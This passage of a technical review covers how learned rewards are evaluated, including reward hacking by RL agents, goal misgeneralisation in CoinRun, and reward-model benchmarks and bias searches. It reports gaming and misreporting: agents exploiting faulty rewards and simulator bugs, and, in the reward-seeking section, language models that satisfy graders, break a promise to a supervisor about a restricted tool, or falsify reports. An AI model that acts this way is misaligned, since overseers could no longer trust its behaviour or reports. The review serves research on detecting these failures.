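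The samplers avoided these loopholes because annotators kept supplying new comparisons. As soon as an exploit became common in the sampler's behaviour, the annotator could mark it as bad. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen rewards. Good behaviour by a sampler is therefore evidence that the whole procedure works while someone keeps labelling. That may be enough for a designer who wants to deploy the sampler and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but argue that such a method has learned a policy and not a reward. A designer who wants to reuse the reward, perhaps with a stronger algorithm or a different network, has to test it on a relearner.

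### Training the sampler for longer

McKinney and colleagues tested whether a better sampler produces a better reward. They used HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for running forwards and loses some for large actions. They learned each reward from 2,000 simulated comparisons, gathered in 50 rounds. They varied only the sampler's training budget, from 1 million to 8 million steps across all rounds. For each budget, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward.

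Samplers with larger budgets earned higher true returns, but relearners trained on the rewards from those samplers earned lower ones. A designer who chose among these rewards by how well the samplers performed would have tended to pick the ones that trained new agents worst.

The comparisons suggest that the mix of clips in the dataset is the reason. With a budget of 8 million steps, the sampler soon ran well, so most of its clips had high true returns. With 1 million steps, it improved slowly, and its clips ranged from poor running to good. McKinney and colleagues conjecture that a dataset of mostly good running lets the network overfit to it and teaches the network little about how to get from bad running to good. They did not test this separately, for example by adding clips of poor running to the dataset of a long-trained sampler.

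The effect also did not appear in a 10-by-10 gridworld, where relearners did about as well as their samplers or slightly better, even with large budgets. The EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards did begin to grow after 400,000 steps of sampler training, so comparing the rewards directly would have shown a decline that had no visible effect on the relearners. McKinney and colleagues suggest that on such a small grid the sampler either finds the best policy in every round or explores too little to learn anything, which rules out a gradual decline.

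### Spurious high values outside the data

A second experiment by McKinney and colleagues shows in more detail how a neglected region makes a relearner fail. A wall with a two-cell gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside and an outside room. The agent earns reward for staying inside. Samplers soon settle there, so their clips contain little information about the outside room.

With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, while almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the reward was instead the average of five networks, each fitted to a different resampling of the comparisons, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same in both cases, so evaluating only them would not have revealed the difference. On a grid this small, McKinney and colleagues could compute each relearner's policy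 from the reward instead of training it, so the optimiser did not cause the poor results.

This happens because an optimiser selects for the highest reward, so one large error is enough to change the policy. Suppose the learned reward is 10 in every inside cell and scatters around 0, with a standard deviation of 4, across 200 outside cells that the data barely constrain. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 200 values will be about 2.75 standard deviations above the average, or 11. The best policy for this reward is to leave the inside room and stay in that cell. Averaging five independent networks divides the standard deviation by √5, to about 1.8, which lowers the highest outside value to about 4.9, so the agent stays inside.

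Ensembles protect less well than the calculation suggests, because real networks trained on overlapping data will share some of their errors, and averaging cannot remove an error that all five have in common. For this fault, direct inspection would have worked as well as retraining. Finding the highest learned reward on the grid takes 400 evaluations, and McKinney and colleagues examined these maxima to explain their result. In a larger environment, as with Mirage, the examiner would need some kind of search.

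They caution that these results all come from simple environments with simple true rewards, and that the failures in Atari may have a different cause. Using an ensemble or training the sampler for less time may not help in larger systems.

### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

Tien and colleagues did not use a sampler, so every policy they trained on a reward was a relearner. They trained the rewards on 52,326 comparisons of runs recorded from an expert policy with random actions added. Before training any policy on a reward, they checked how often the reward correctly predicted held-out comparisons.

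| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the last task, a robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. The trained robot held its tool near the spot and turned the last section of its arm in circles. The learned reward gave this behavior 16.6 and proper scratching 10.3, although their true returns were −47.2 and 248.4. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved since the last contact and does not press too hard. The network had all the necessary inputs but did not learn to combine them, even with more data, a larger network and perfect labels. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred.

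Held-out accuracy, a form of direct inspection, was a poor guide to the quality of the trained policy in these experiments. Tien and colleagues compared simulated raters who always chose the better run with noisy raters who chose at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. Rewards learned from the noisy raters had held-out accuracy at least as high, but the policies trained on them were far worse. EPIC distance was misleading in the same way as for the enlarged network. It ranked the noisy raters' rewards as better on the recorded runs, but as worse on the states that agents visited during policy training.

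They also added a penalty to keep the agent near the recorded data. Performance became even worse, because the penalty relied on a separate learned network that the agent could also exploit.

Some faults are easier to find by inspection. In one version of the feeding task, the reward network received the position of the spoon but no information about the food. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth and spill the food, and its success rate fell from 97 to 4 percent. Someone who read the list of inputs could have predicted that the reward would not distinguish a full spoon from an empty one.

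### Weak and strong agents

A relearner may also be too weak to find a loophole. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this with nine faulty rewards in four environments: simulated traffic, a simulated epidemic, the Atari game Riverraid and a simulation of a diabetic patient's blood glucose. They wrote the rewards by hand, so the experiment concerns how agents exploit errors, not how reward learning produces them. For each reward, they trained policies whose parameter counts varied by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand.

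| Environment | Fault in the reward | Does the true return fall as networks grow? | Does behaviour change suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives too little weight to health | No | No |
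| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The clearest example is a reward for the average speed of all cars, given to an agent whose car has to merge onto a busy highway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little, but networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars drive at 30 metres per second and slow to 25 when the agent's car joins them. The average speed is 25 if it merges and (20 × 30 + 0)/21 ≈ 28.6 if it stands still. The faulty reward is therefore higher when the car stands still, even though its passengers never arrive.

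A designer who tested this reward with a small network would have seen sensible merging and accepted the reward. For a later test, one of the three researchers labelled 23 policies of different sizes trained on the average-speed reward, leaving out ambiguous cases. Sixteen were acceptable and seven were problematic, so a designer who had trained only one of these, picked at random, would have had about a 70 percent chance of accepting the reward.

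Agents can also become stronger through longer training or finer control over their actions, not just through larger networks. In Riverraid, the reward that undervalued smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but longer training first raised the true return and then lowered it. In traffic, letting the agent choose its acceleration more precisely lowered the true return while the faulty reward stayed about the same. If a reward passes the rollout method, the result therefore applies, at most, to agents no stronger in any of these respects than the one tested. Several of the changes were sudden, so results from small agents may not show a trend that warns of the failure.

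Correlating the two rewards also gave little warning. Pan and colleagues computed the correlation between true and faulty returns over 30 runs and found it clearly positive in most cases, including some in which the stronger agents exploited the reward. Scoring the right pair of inputs would have been more informative. An examiner who thought of leaving a car on the ramp could have found the traffic fault with the calculation above.

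Another failure occurred in Riverraid, where the reward with the shooting penalty rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents discovered a bug in the simulator that stops the plane at the start of the level, where it can survive indefinitely without shooting. Examining the reward alone would not have revealed this failure, because it came from the combination of the reward and the environment. An examiner who didn't know about the bug would have had no reason to check how the reward scored a stationary plane.

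Watching the trained policies is also hard to automate. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a trusted one and flag large differences. A useful detector should nearly always score a problematic policy higher than an acceptable one. Across five sets of policies, the three main detectors did this for between 45 and 89 percent of random pairs, where chance is 50 percent. Every detector fell below 60 percent on at least one set.

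### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Retraining can also lead a designer to blame a correct reward, as the CoinRun example showed. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran that experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, giving agents 10 points for the coin and no other reward. When the researchers moved the coin away from the right-hand end of the level, the agents still avoided obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what its reward specified.

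Examining the reward directly cannot reveal this failure, because the reward is correct. A saliency map would highlight the coin, and the EPIC distance from the true reward would be zero. Scoring the bad rollout with the training reward, as Tien and colleagues did for Reacher, does distinguish this failure from a wrong reward. An agent that exploits a wrong reward scores high on it, but an agent that runs past the coin and finishes the level scores 0 out of 10.

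Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, a second network that guides the policy's training by estimating how much reward the agent can expect from each situation. They showed it 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases. Although the reward was for the coin, the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, and the policy had learned to move right. Someone who examined the critic would have found that something was wrong but mispredicted what the agent would do.

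In another task, agents opened chests with keys and earned reward only for the chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. This resembles the confusion of means and ends that Marklund and colleagues analysed, but here the fault is in the policy rather than the reward. The two faults can look the same in rollouts, but fixing the reward fault requires a new reward, while fixing the policy fault requires different training levels.

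In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of a level could find coins placed anywhere. Another paper, *CoinRun* (2023), again found the failure in an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. It reports that a method called ACE avoided the problem by letting the agent keep learning in the test levels, without any information about the reward there.

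### Measuring reward-seeking in language models

A language model can learn another wrong goal: satisfying whatever grades it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor after release. In one of their examples, a model trained for capabilities is asked for a random odd number. Stray metadata in the prompt indicates that the grader rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

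Such a model may behave perfectly as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour, so ordinary rollouts cannot distinguish it from a model that does what its developers intended. Højmark and colleagues therefore change what the model has learned about the grader and measure whether its behaviour follows. They take two copies of the model and train them further on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. For the first copy, the documents state that graders reward a feature f and that another authority, such as the developer, prefers its opposite. For the second copy, they state the reverse. In the main tests, f is a harmless matter of coding style, such as writing a loop in Python's compact form instead of the longer one. The measure is

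$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where G stands for the grader's preference and D for the other authority's. If the first copy uses the compact form 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that follows the developer has a negative gap. Setting the grader against another authority rules out a simpler explanation. If the documents mentioned only the grader, the model might use the compact form because it inferred that users like it too, or merely because it had read about it so often.

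Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of a model from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the gaps between other authorities stayed close to zero. They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't complete the task without the tool. What the documents had taught the model about the grader affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

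The researchers validated the measure on models whose tendencies they knew. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5 changed much less. The researchers also trained three models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the gaps correctly identified whom each model favoured. Because the unmodified model also had a positive gap, such a gap alone does not identify a reward hacker, and comparisons between versions of the same model are easier to interpret than a single score. The upward trend also comes from a single training run.

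Højmark and colleagues argue that a perfect grader would not solve the problem, because a reward-seeking model might still behave differently when it isn't being graded. They point out that training against the bad behaviour may only teach the model more about what the grader rewards. A designer could therefore inspect the reward and find it sound, train a policy on it and see only good rollouts, and still have a model whose honesty depends on whether it expects a grader to reward honesty.

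## Do test scores of language reward models predict the trained model?

Developers training a language model can choose among dozens of published reward models, but training a policy on every candidate would cost too much. Most developers instead look at a test score, which is the share of answers that a reward model ranks correctly. Since 2024, several groups have trained policies on many reward models to see whether these scores predict how well the trained policies perform.

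### Scoring ranked answers

A typical test item consists of a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The reward model scores each answer separately and gets the item right if the better answer scores higher. Accuracy is the share of items it gets right, so guessing gives 50 percent. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by setting one right answer against three wrong ones in most items, which lowers the accuracy from guessing to 25 percent. Its 1,865 prompts cover six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In one area, each prompt has an added constraint, such as a ban on the letter u, and a program checked which answers obeyed it.

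Running this test on a reward model with 8 billion parameters takes about 8 minutes. Training a policy on a reward model took Malik and colleagues two days on 16 graphics processors (GPUs), several thousand times as much computing. Measuring accuracy also requires only labels marking the better answer, not the true reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason for accuracy's popularity.

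High accuracy suggests good training results only if the test answers resemble those the policy will produce. Accuracy also counts every ranking error as equally harmful and doesn't measure how far apart the scores of two answers are. Because each reward model has a single accuracy figure, choosing by accuracy implies that the same reward model is best for every policy.

### Training policies on many reward models

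*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce different policies. Frick and colleagues studied the same question that year in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-Align* that this second study trained its policies on a fixed set of answers, so a policy could not discover new answers that the reward model overrates.

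Malik and colleagues trained policies on 17 reward models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Every policy started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that averaged 54.1 points on nine tasks before this training. They also tried best-of-n sampling on a partly different set of tasks, drawing 16 answers and keeping the one the reward model scored highest.

| Reward models | Number | Test score | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
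|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Built from Tulu, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, deliberately spoiled with reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |

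The test identifies the spoiled reward models, but among the other fourteen, higher test scores went with worse PPO results (a correlation of about −0.7), because the models that match the policy poorly happen to have the highest scores. Training on the highest-scoring reward model raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points, while training on one that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1. Among the nine well-matched models, a 19-point difference in test score made almost no difference to the policy.

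Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should share its lineage with the policy, meaning that both descend from the same trained model. Sharing only a base model, as Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct do, is not enough. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. The evidence comes from one starting policy and only three reward models of a different lineage. It is also uncertain why lineage matters. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers from the model they were built on, but did not show that this harms training.

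How well a reward model's test score predicts the trained model can depend on the test. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models, using prompts in several languages, and then tested the resulting models on questions about different cultures. The reward models' accuracy on M-RewardBench, a translation of an older English benchmark, explained less than 10 percent of the variation in the results (r² below 0.1), while their accuracy on the paper's own benchmark, CARB, explained more than 60 percent. CARB has 8,576 items on the values, idioms, common knowledge and safety norms of ten cultures.

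The reward models and policies were the same in both comparisons, so the difference must come from the benchmarks. CARB covers what the policies later had to do. GPT-4o helped to build CARB and also graded two of its three sets of questions, which could inflate the agreement, but the agreement also held for the third set, which has an answer key. Zhang and colleagues' reward models came from various base models too, so differences in base model do not always prevent test scores from predicting how the trained policy performs.

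*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports weaker correlations for reward models that must fit individual users' preferences. The best of three benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, and the other two never exceeded 0.15.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues studied reward models that write out a justification before they choose the better answer. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks, including 74.1 and 74.7 percent on HelpSteer3. Lai and colleagues trained the same policy on each. The reward rose steadily both times, but the policy trained on Qwen3-14B improved at its tasks while the one trained on RRM-32B collapsed.

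One possible reason is that a reward model can choose the right answer for the wrong reason. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic answer to an insensitive one, but justifies its choice by saying that the sympathetic answer has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgements may learn to write bullet points. On HelpSteer3, 59 percent of RRM-32B's correct choices had a flawed justification, compared with 40 percent for Qwen3-14B. Counting only choices that were right for the right reason lowers RRM-32B's score from 74.7 to 30.6 percent and Qwen3-14B's from 74.1 to 44.5 percent. Across the reward models used for training, the correlation with policy performance was 0.947 for this stricter score and 0.366 for ordinary accuracy. Two other benchmarks gave similar results.

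This contrast depends mostly on one reward model. The comparison apparently covers seven, and without RRM-32B the published averages give a correlation of about 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score. Lai and colleagues had trained two of the remaining six to give good justifications. They also used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write the reference justifications and to judge whether others matched them, although they checked its verdicts against human annotators'. Still, the one reward model that ruined the policy trained on it did poorly on the stricter score, while its ordinary accuracy was level with that of a good reward model.

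### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over a policy's answers to a prompt.

Suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C each a third of the time and almost never gives D. The true order is A, B, C, D.

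| | Flat reward model | Spread-out reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0.92 | 1 |
| Score of B | 0.91 | 0 |
| Score of C | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Score of D | −1 | −1 |
| Accuracy over the six pairs | 100% | 83% |
| Reward variance | 0.00007 | 0.17 |

PPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods. In the simplest case, they change an answer's logit, the number from which the model computes the answer's probability, at the rate

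$$\pi(y)\,\left[r(y)-V\right]$$

Here π(y) is the current probability of answer y, r(y) is its score and V is the average score of the policy's answers. A scores 0.01 above the average under the flat reward model and 0.5 above it under the spread-out one. Training therefore raises A's logit fifty times faster at first with the spread-out model, even though that model is less accurate. Rescaling the scores to a common range would not remove this difference, because both models' scores already run from −1 to about 1. Nearly all of the flat model's range separates one answer that the policy never gives from the others.

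The flat reward model could still train a different policy well. If a policy produced A half the time and D the other half, the variance would be 0.92. Reward variance therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy, so no benchmark that tests only the reward model can measure it.

Razin and colleagues prove that raising the expected true reward by a given amount takes time at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. They also prove that training on a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training on one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly, though only for simplified policies in which each answer has its own logit. In their experiments, with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, some policies did better when trained on an imperfect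 reward model with high variance than on the true reward.

With a fixed training budget, a reward that is correct but flat can therefore cause a false alarm.

### Errors that help or do no harm

Shang and colleagues show that a wrong score can even speed up learning. In their example, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. Suppose the policy gives the best answer 1 percent of the time, the mediocre one 30 percent and bad ones 69 percent. The average reward is then −0.44. By the formula above, the logit of the best answer rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, and that of the mediocre answer at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372. Training on the true reward therefore raises the mediocre answer's logit about 26 times as fast, and the policy can get stuck on that answer for a long time.

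If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a score of −1, the average falls to −0.98 and only the best answer scores above the average. The policy then moves straight towards the best answer. An accuracy test would count the score as an error, because the reward model no longer ranks the mediocre answer above the bad ones.

Other errors make little difference. An answer that scores below the policy's average generally doesn't gain probability, whatever its exact score. A wrong score also has little effect if the policy almost never gives the answer, at least in a short training run. In the theorem behind this claim, the threshold for "almost never" shrinks exponentially with training time, so the theorem gives little assurance that a rare, overrated answer will stay harmless in a long run.

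From this analysis Shang and colleagues derive harm-aware accuracy. Ordinary accuracy requires every wrong answer y⁻ to score below the right answer y⁺. Harm-aware accuracy also accepts an item if every wrong answer scores below V̄, an estimate of the average score of the policy's own answers:

$$\max_k r(y_k^-)<\max\left\{r(y^+),\,\bar V\right\}$$

For example, the right answer may score 0.2 and the wrong one 0.3 when the policy's own answers average 0.5. This is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training won't make the wrong answer more likely. Training probably won't make the right answer more likely either, which is a loss if that answer is better than what the policy usually produces, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't include that loss.

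To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on 13 reward models, three times each, with another reward model standing in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy. But neither reached a rank correlation of 0.4, and some correlations were negative. Scores on the benchmark of Malik and colleagues were much less predictive than scores on examples from the policy's training set. A developer can improve the prediction by testing reward models on the prompts she plans to train with. Harm-aware accuracy also requires sampling answers from the policy, which takes little compute compared with training it.

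Shang and colleagues suspect that better formulas for accuracy can help only to a limited extent, because a ranking contains little information about the true reward and benchmarks omit many relevant answers.

### Best-of-n sampling as a check

Best-of-n sampling is a middle option between inspecting a reward model directly and training a policy on it. The developer samples several answers per prompt from the unchanged language model, then judges the ones that the reward model scores highest, by reading them or grading them on a task. This involves no policy training, but it selects for high reward as training does, so it can reveal answers that the reward model overrates.

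The usual measure of how far a policy has moved from the original model is the KL divergence. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probability, taken over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute it as

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

| n | KL divergence |
|---|---|
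| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |

Drawing 64 answers takes 16 times as much computation as drawing 4, but increases the divergence only fivefold. Gao and colleagues had to draw 60,000 answers to reach a divergence of 10.

The formula assumes that the n answers are almost never identical. If a model can answer only yes or no, with equal probability, best-of-4 returns the preferred answer 15 times in 16, and the actual divergence is 0.46, not the 0.64 given by the formula. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) instead proposes estimating the divergence from how probable the chosen answers were under the original model.

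Most of the saving in compute comes from reusing answers. Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers per prompt once and had 113 reward models rank the same sets. Training a policy on each reward model would have taken about 87,000 GPU hours, judging by their PPO runs. Average test scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results, and nothing in the study predicted PPO results nearly as well. This is partly because the reward model does much the same thing in the test and in best-of-16 sampling, picking one answer from a small set. Malik and colleagues also chose a fairly weak language model to write the answers, because stronger models got too many of the 16 right and left the reward models little to choose between.

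Best-of-n can still mispredict the results of training. The three Llama-based reward models had the best results of all 17 in best-of-16 sampling, but PPO with them gave worse results than PPO with any other reward model except the spoiled ones. One possible reason is that best-of-n, like accuracy, depends only on the order of the scores. The flat reward model in the example above would pick A every time A appeared, so best-of-n would not show how slowly a policy learns from it.

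Best-of-n also misses answers that the reward model overrates but the original model seldom produces. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears among 16 samples about 1.6 percent of the time and among 64 samples about 6 percent. Reinforcement learning can gradually raise that probability until the policy produces little else.

### Over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can pursue an imperfect reward before the true reward falls. A reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human raters, and its scores served as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices and then optimised policies against these. The true reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, it followed

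$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α describes the initial gain and β how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be a true reward of 1.25 at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Best-of-64 would give 1.15, so a developer who stopped there would see only improvement. The two methods also use up divergence differently. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so equal divergence does not mean an equally severe test.

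Some of these results favoured checks that need little computation. Reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons seemed to withstand optimisation about equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data, although Gao and colleagues call the evidence weak. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion, whereas in the experiments of Pan and colleagues larger networks often exploited faulty rewards more. But all the reward models had the same architecture and learned from the same simulated rater, so the experiment did not include the mismatches that later undermined the predictions of Malik and colleagues.

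Recent work has found over-optimisation in newer models, such as the policy that Lai and colleagues trained on RRM-32B, and has begun to trace its causes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. Across 16 answers, the policy's internal activations differed clearly between the over-optimised and the normal ones. The paper proposes giving the reward model these activations during training so that it can adapt as the policy changes. This might catch over-optimisation earlier than reading the answers would, but it requires a policy already in training.

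The way researchers report training results can hide over-optimisation. Malik and colleagues, for example, report results for the best intermediate version of each policy from several PPO settings. A reward model that ruins its policy late in training can therefore get the same result as one that never does.

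## Searching language reward models for biases, and planting known ones

Accuracy on ranked answers shows how often a reward model is right, but not which features of an answer it overrates, such as length or flattery. Researchers have developed several ways to search for such biases without training a policy. In the reverse experiment, they plant a known bias in the reward, train a policy on it and measure how long the bias takes to show.

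### Changing one feature of an answer

A paired test compares the scores of two versions of an answer that differ in one feature. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks what accuracy to expect from an updated model. In one version, the answer is around 70 percent. The other version adds a sentence that restates this. Suppose the short version scores 2.0 and the padded one 2.5. From this difference of 0.5, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a person would pick the padded version 62 percent of the time, although it adds no information.

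The result from one pair could be due to chance, so the examiner repeats the test on many prompts. If the padded version wins 150 of 200 pairs, its win rate is 75 percent with a standard error of about 3 points, which practically rules out chance. The test takes 400 passes through the reward model.

Long answers in an existing dataset might also be more accurate, so simply comparing their average score with that of short answers would not isolate the effect of length. Pairing solves this problem only if the rewriting changes nothing else. The rewriter is usually a language model, which may correct a mistake or soften the tone while adding the feature. He and colleagues cite an earlier method that corrects for this by rewriting twice, so that both versions it compares have passed through the rewriter.

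A paired test also finds only the biases someone thought to test for. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five reward models, including the one leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, for a preference for long answers, agreement with the user, overconfidence, and biases related to the style of particular language models and the order of answer options.

Even a clear difference in score doesn't prove that a policy will exploit it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) includes one of the few checks of this. It trains policies with DPO, an algorithm that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Biased reward models choose which answers are preferred. The trained policies wrote longer answers with more bold text, but did not consistently use more exclamation marks.

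### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched for biases without having to guess them first. They gave ten reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token (a word, piece of a word or symbol) in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in the models based on Llama 3 and about 256,000 in those based on Gemma. Nine of the ten reward models ranked among the top twenty on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

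Christian and colleagues found that reward models systematically undervalued words for identity groups. One model with 2 billion parameters gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE". It scored the word "blacks" near the bottom, at −9.25, close to "killers" and "massacres" at −9.31. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful answers may be responsible. Raters reject many offensive answers that mention these groups, so a reward model could learn to penalise the mention itself.

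The models also overrated common words, and their rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing, the models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, and a negative prompt reversed this. An examiner who tries only one prompt can therefore mistake an effect of its wording for a stable preference.

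Christian and colleagues also examined policies by listing the words that trained language models were most likely to answer with. These tended to be common words such as "The" and "A", which reveal nothing about values, although they note that a different prompt might have worked better. Rollouts are a poor way to find an undervalued word in any case, because a policy trained to avoid a word leaves it out, and readers seldom notice that it is missing.

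At 100 answers per second, scoring 128,000 tokens takes about 21 minutes, but scoring every two-token answer would take more than five years. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues therefore used a search that chooses which token to replace next with gradients, and found similar biases. This search doesn't cover every possible answer, so it loses the main advantage of the one-word version.

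Some of these preferences come from the language model that a developer turns into a reward model, not from the preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models and found significant differences in the values they favour. Auditing the human comparisons would not reveal a bias that the model had before it was trained on them.

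### Letting a language model suggest the biases

Single words cannot reveal a preference for a style or a kind of argument. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to propose biases as short descriptions and refine them over several rounds. The method recovered known biases and found new ones. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favoured answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. The paper also reports evidence that repeatedly refining the best candidates works better than proposing many at once and keeping the best.

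If a policy exploited both of these biases, someone reading its rollouts would notice the extra spaces immediately, but would have to check facts to discover that an answer was invented. Searching the reward model is most useful for faults like the second, where bad behaviour looks like good behaviour.

He and colleagues went further and trained the model that proposes the biases. This model, the explainer, is given two answers and told which one the reward model scored higher, and it lists possible reasons. Another language model then adds the stated feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. The researchers train the explainer using reasons that pass both tests as good examples and reasons that fail as bad ones. Once trained, the explainer can suggest reasons for a new pair without any rewriting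 of the answers.

On 300 new pairs, 38 to 48 percent of the trained explainers' reasons passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer. For GPT-4o, which had no such training, 35 to 38 percent passed. More than half of the reasons failed, so an examiner should run both tests on a reason before acting on it.

From 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six features that a policy might exploit:

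- padding
- polished wording
- repeating the user's details
- mentioning loosely related uses
- firmer wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

In the example about accuracy, the last of these is a claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence", a figure that isn't in the question. But repeating the user's details can also show that an answer takes them into account. The tests establish that the reward model rewards a feature, but a person has to decide whether it should.

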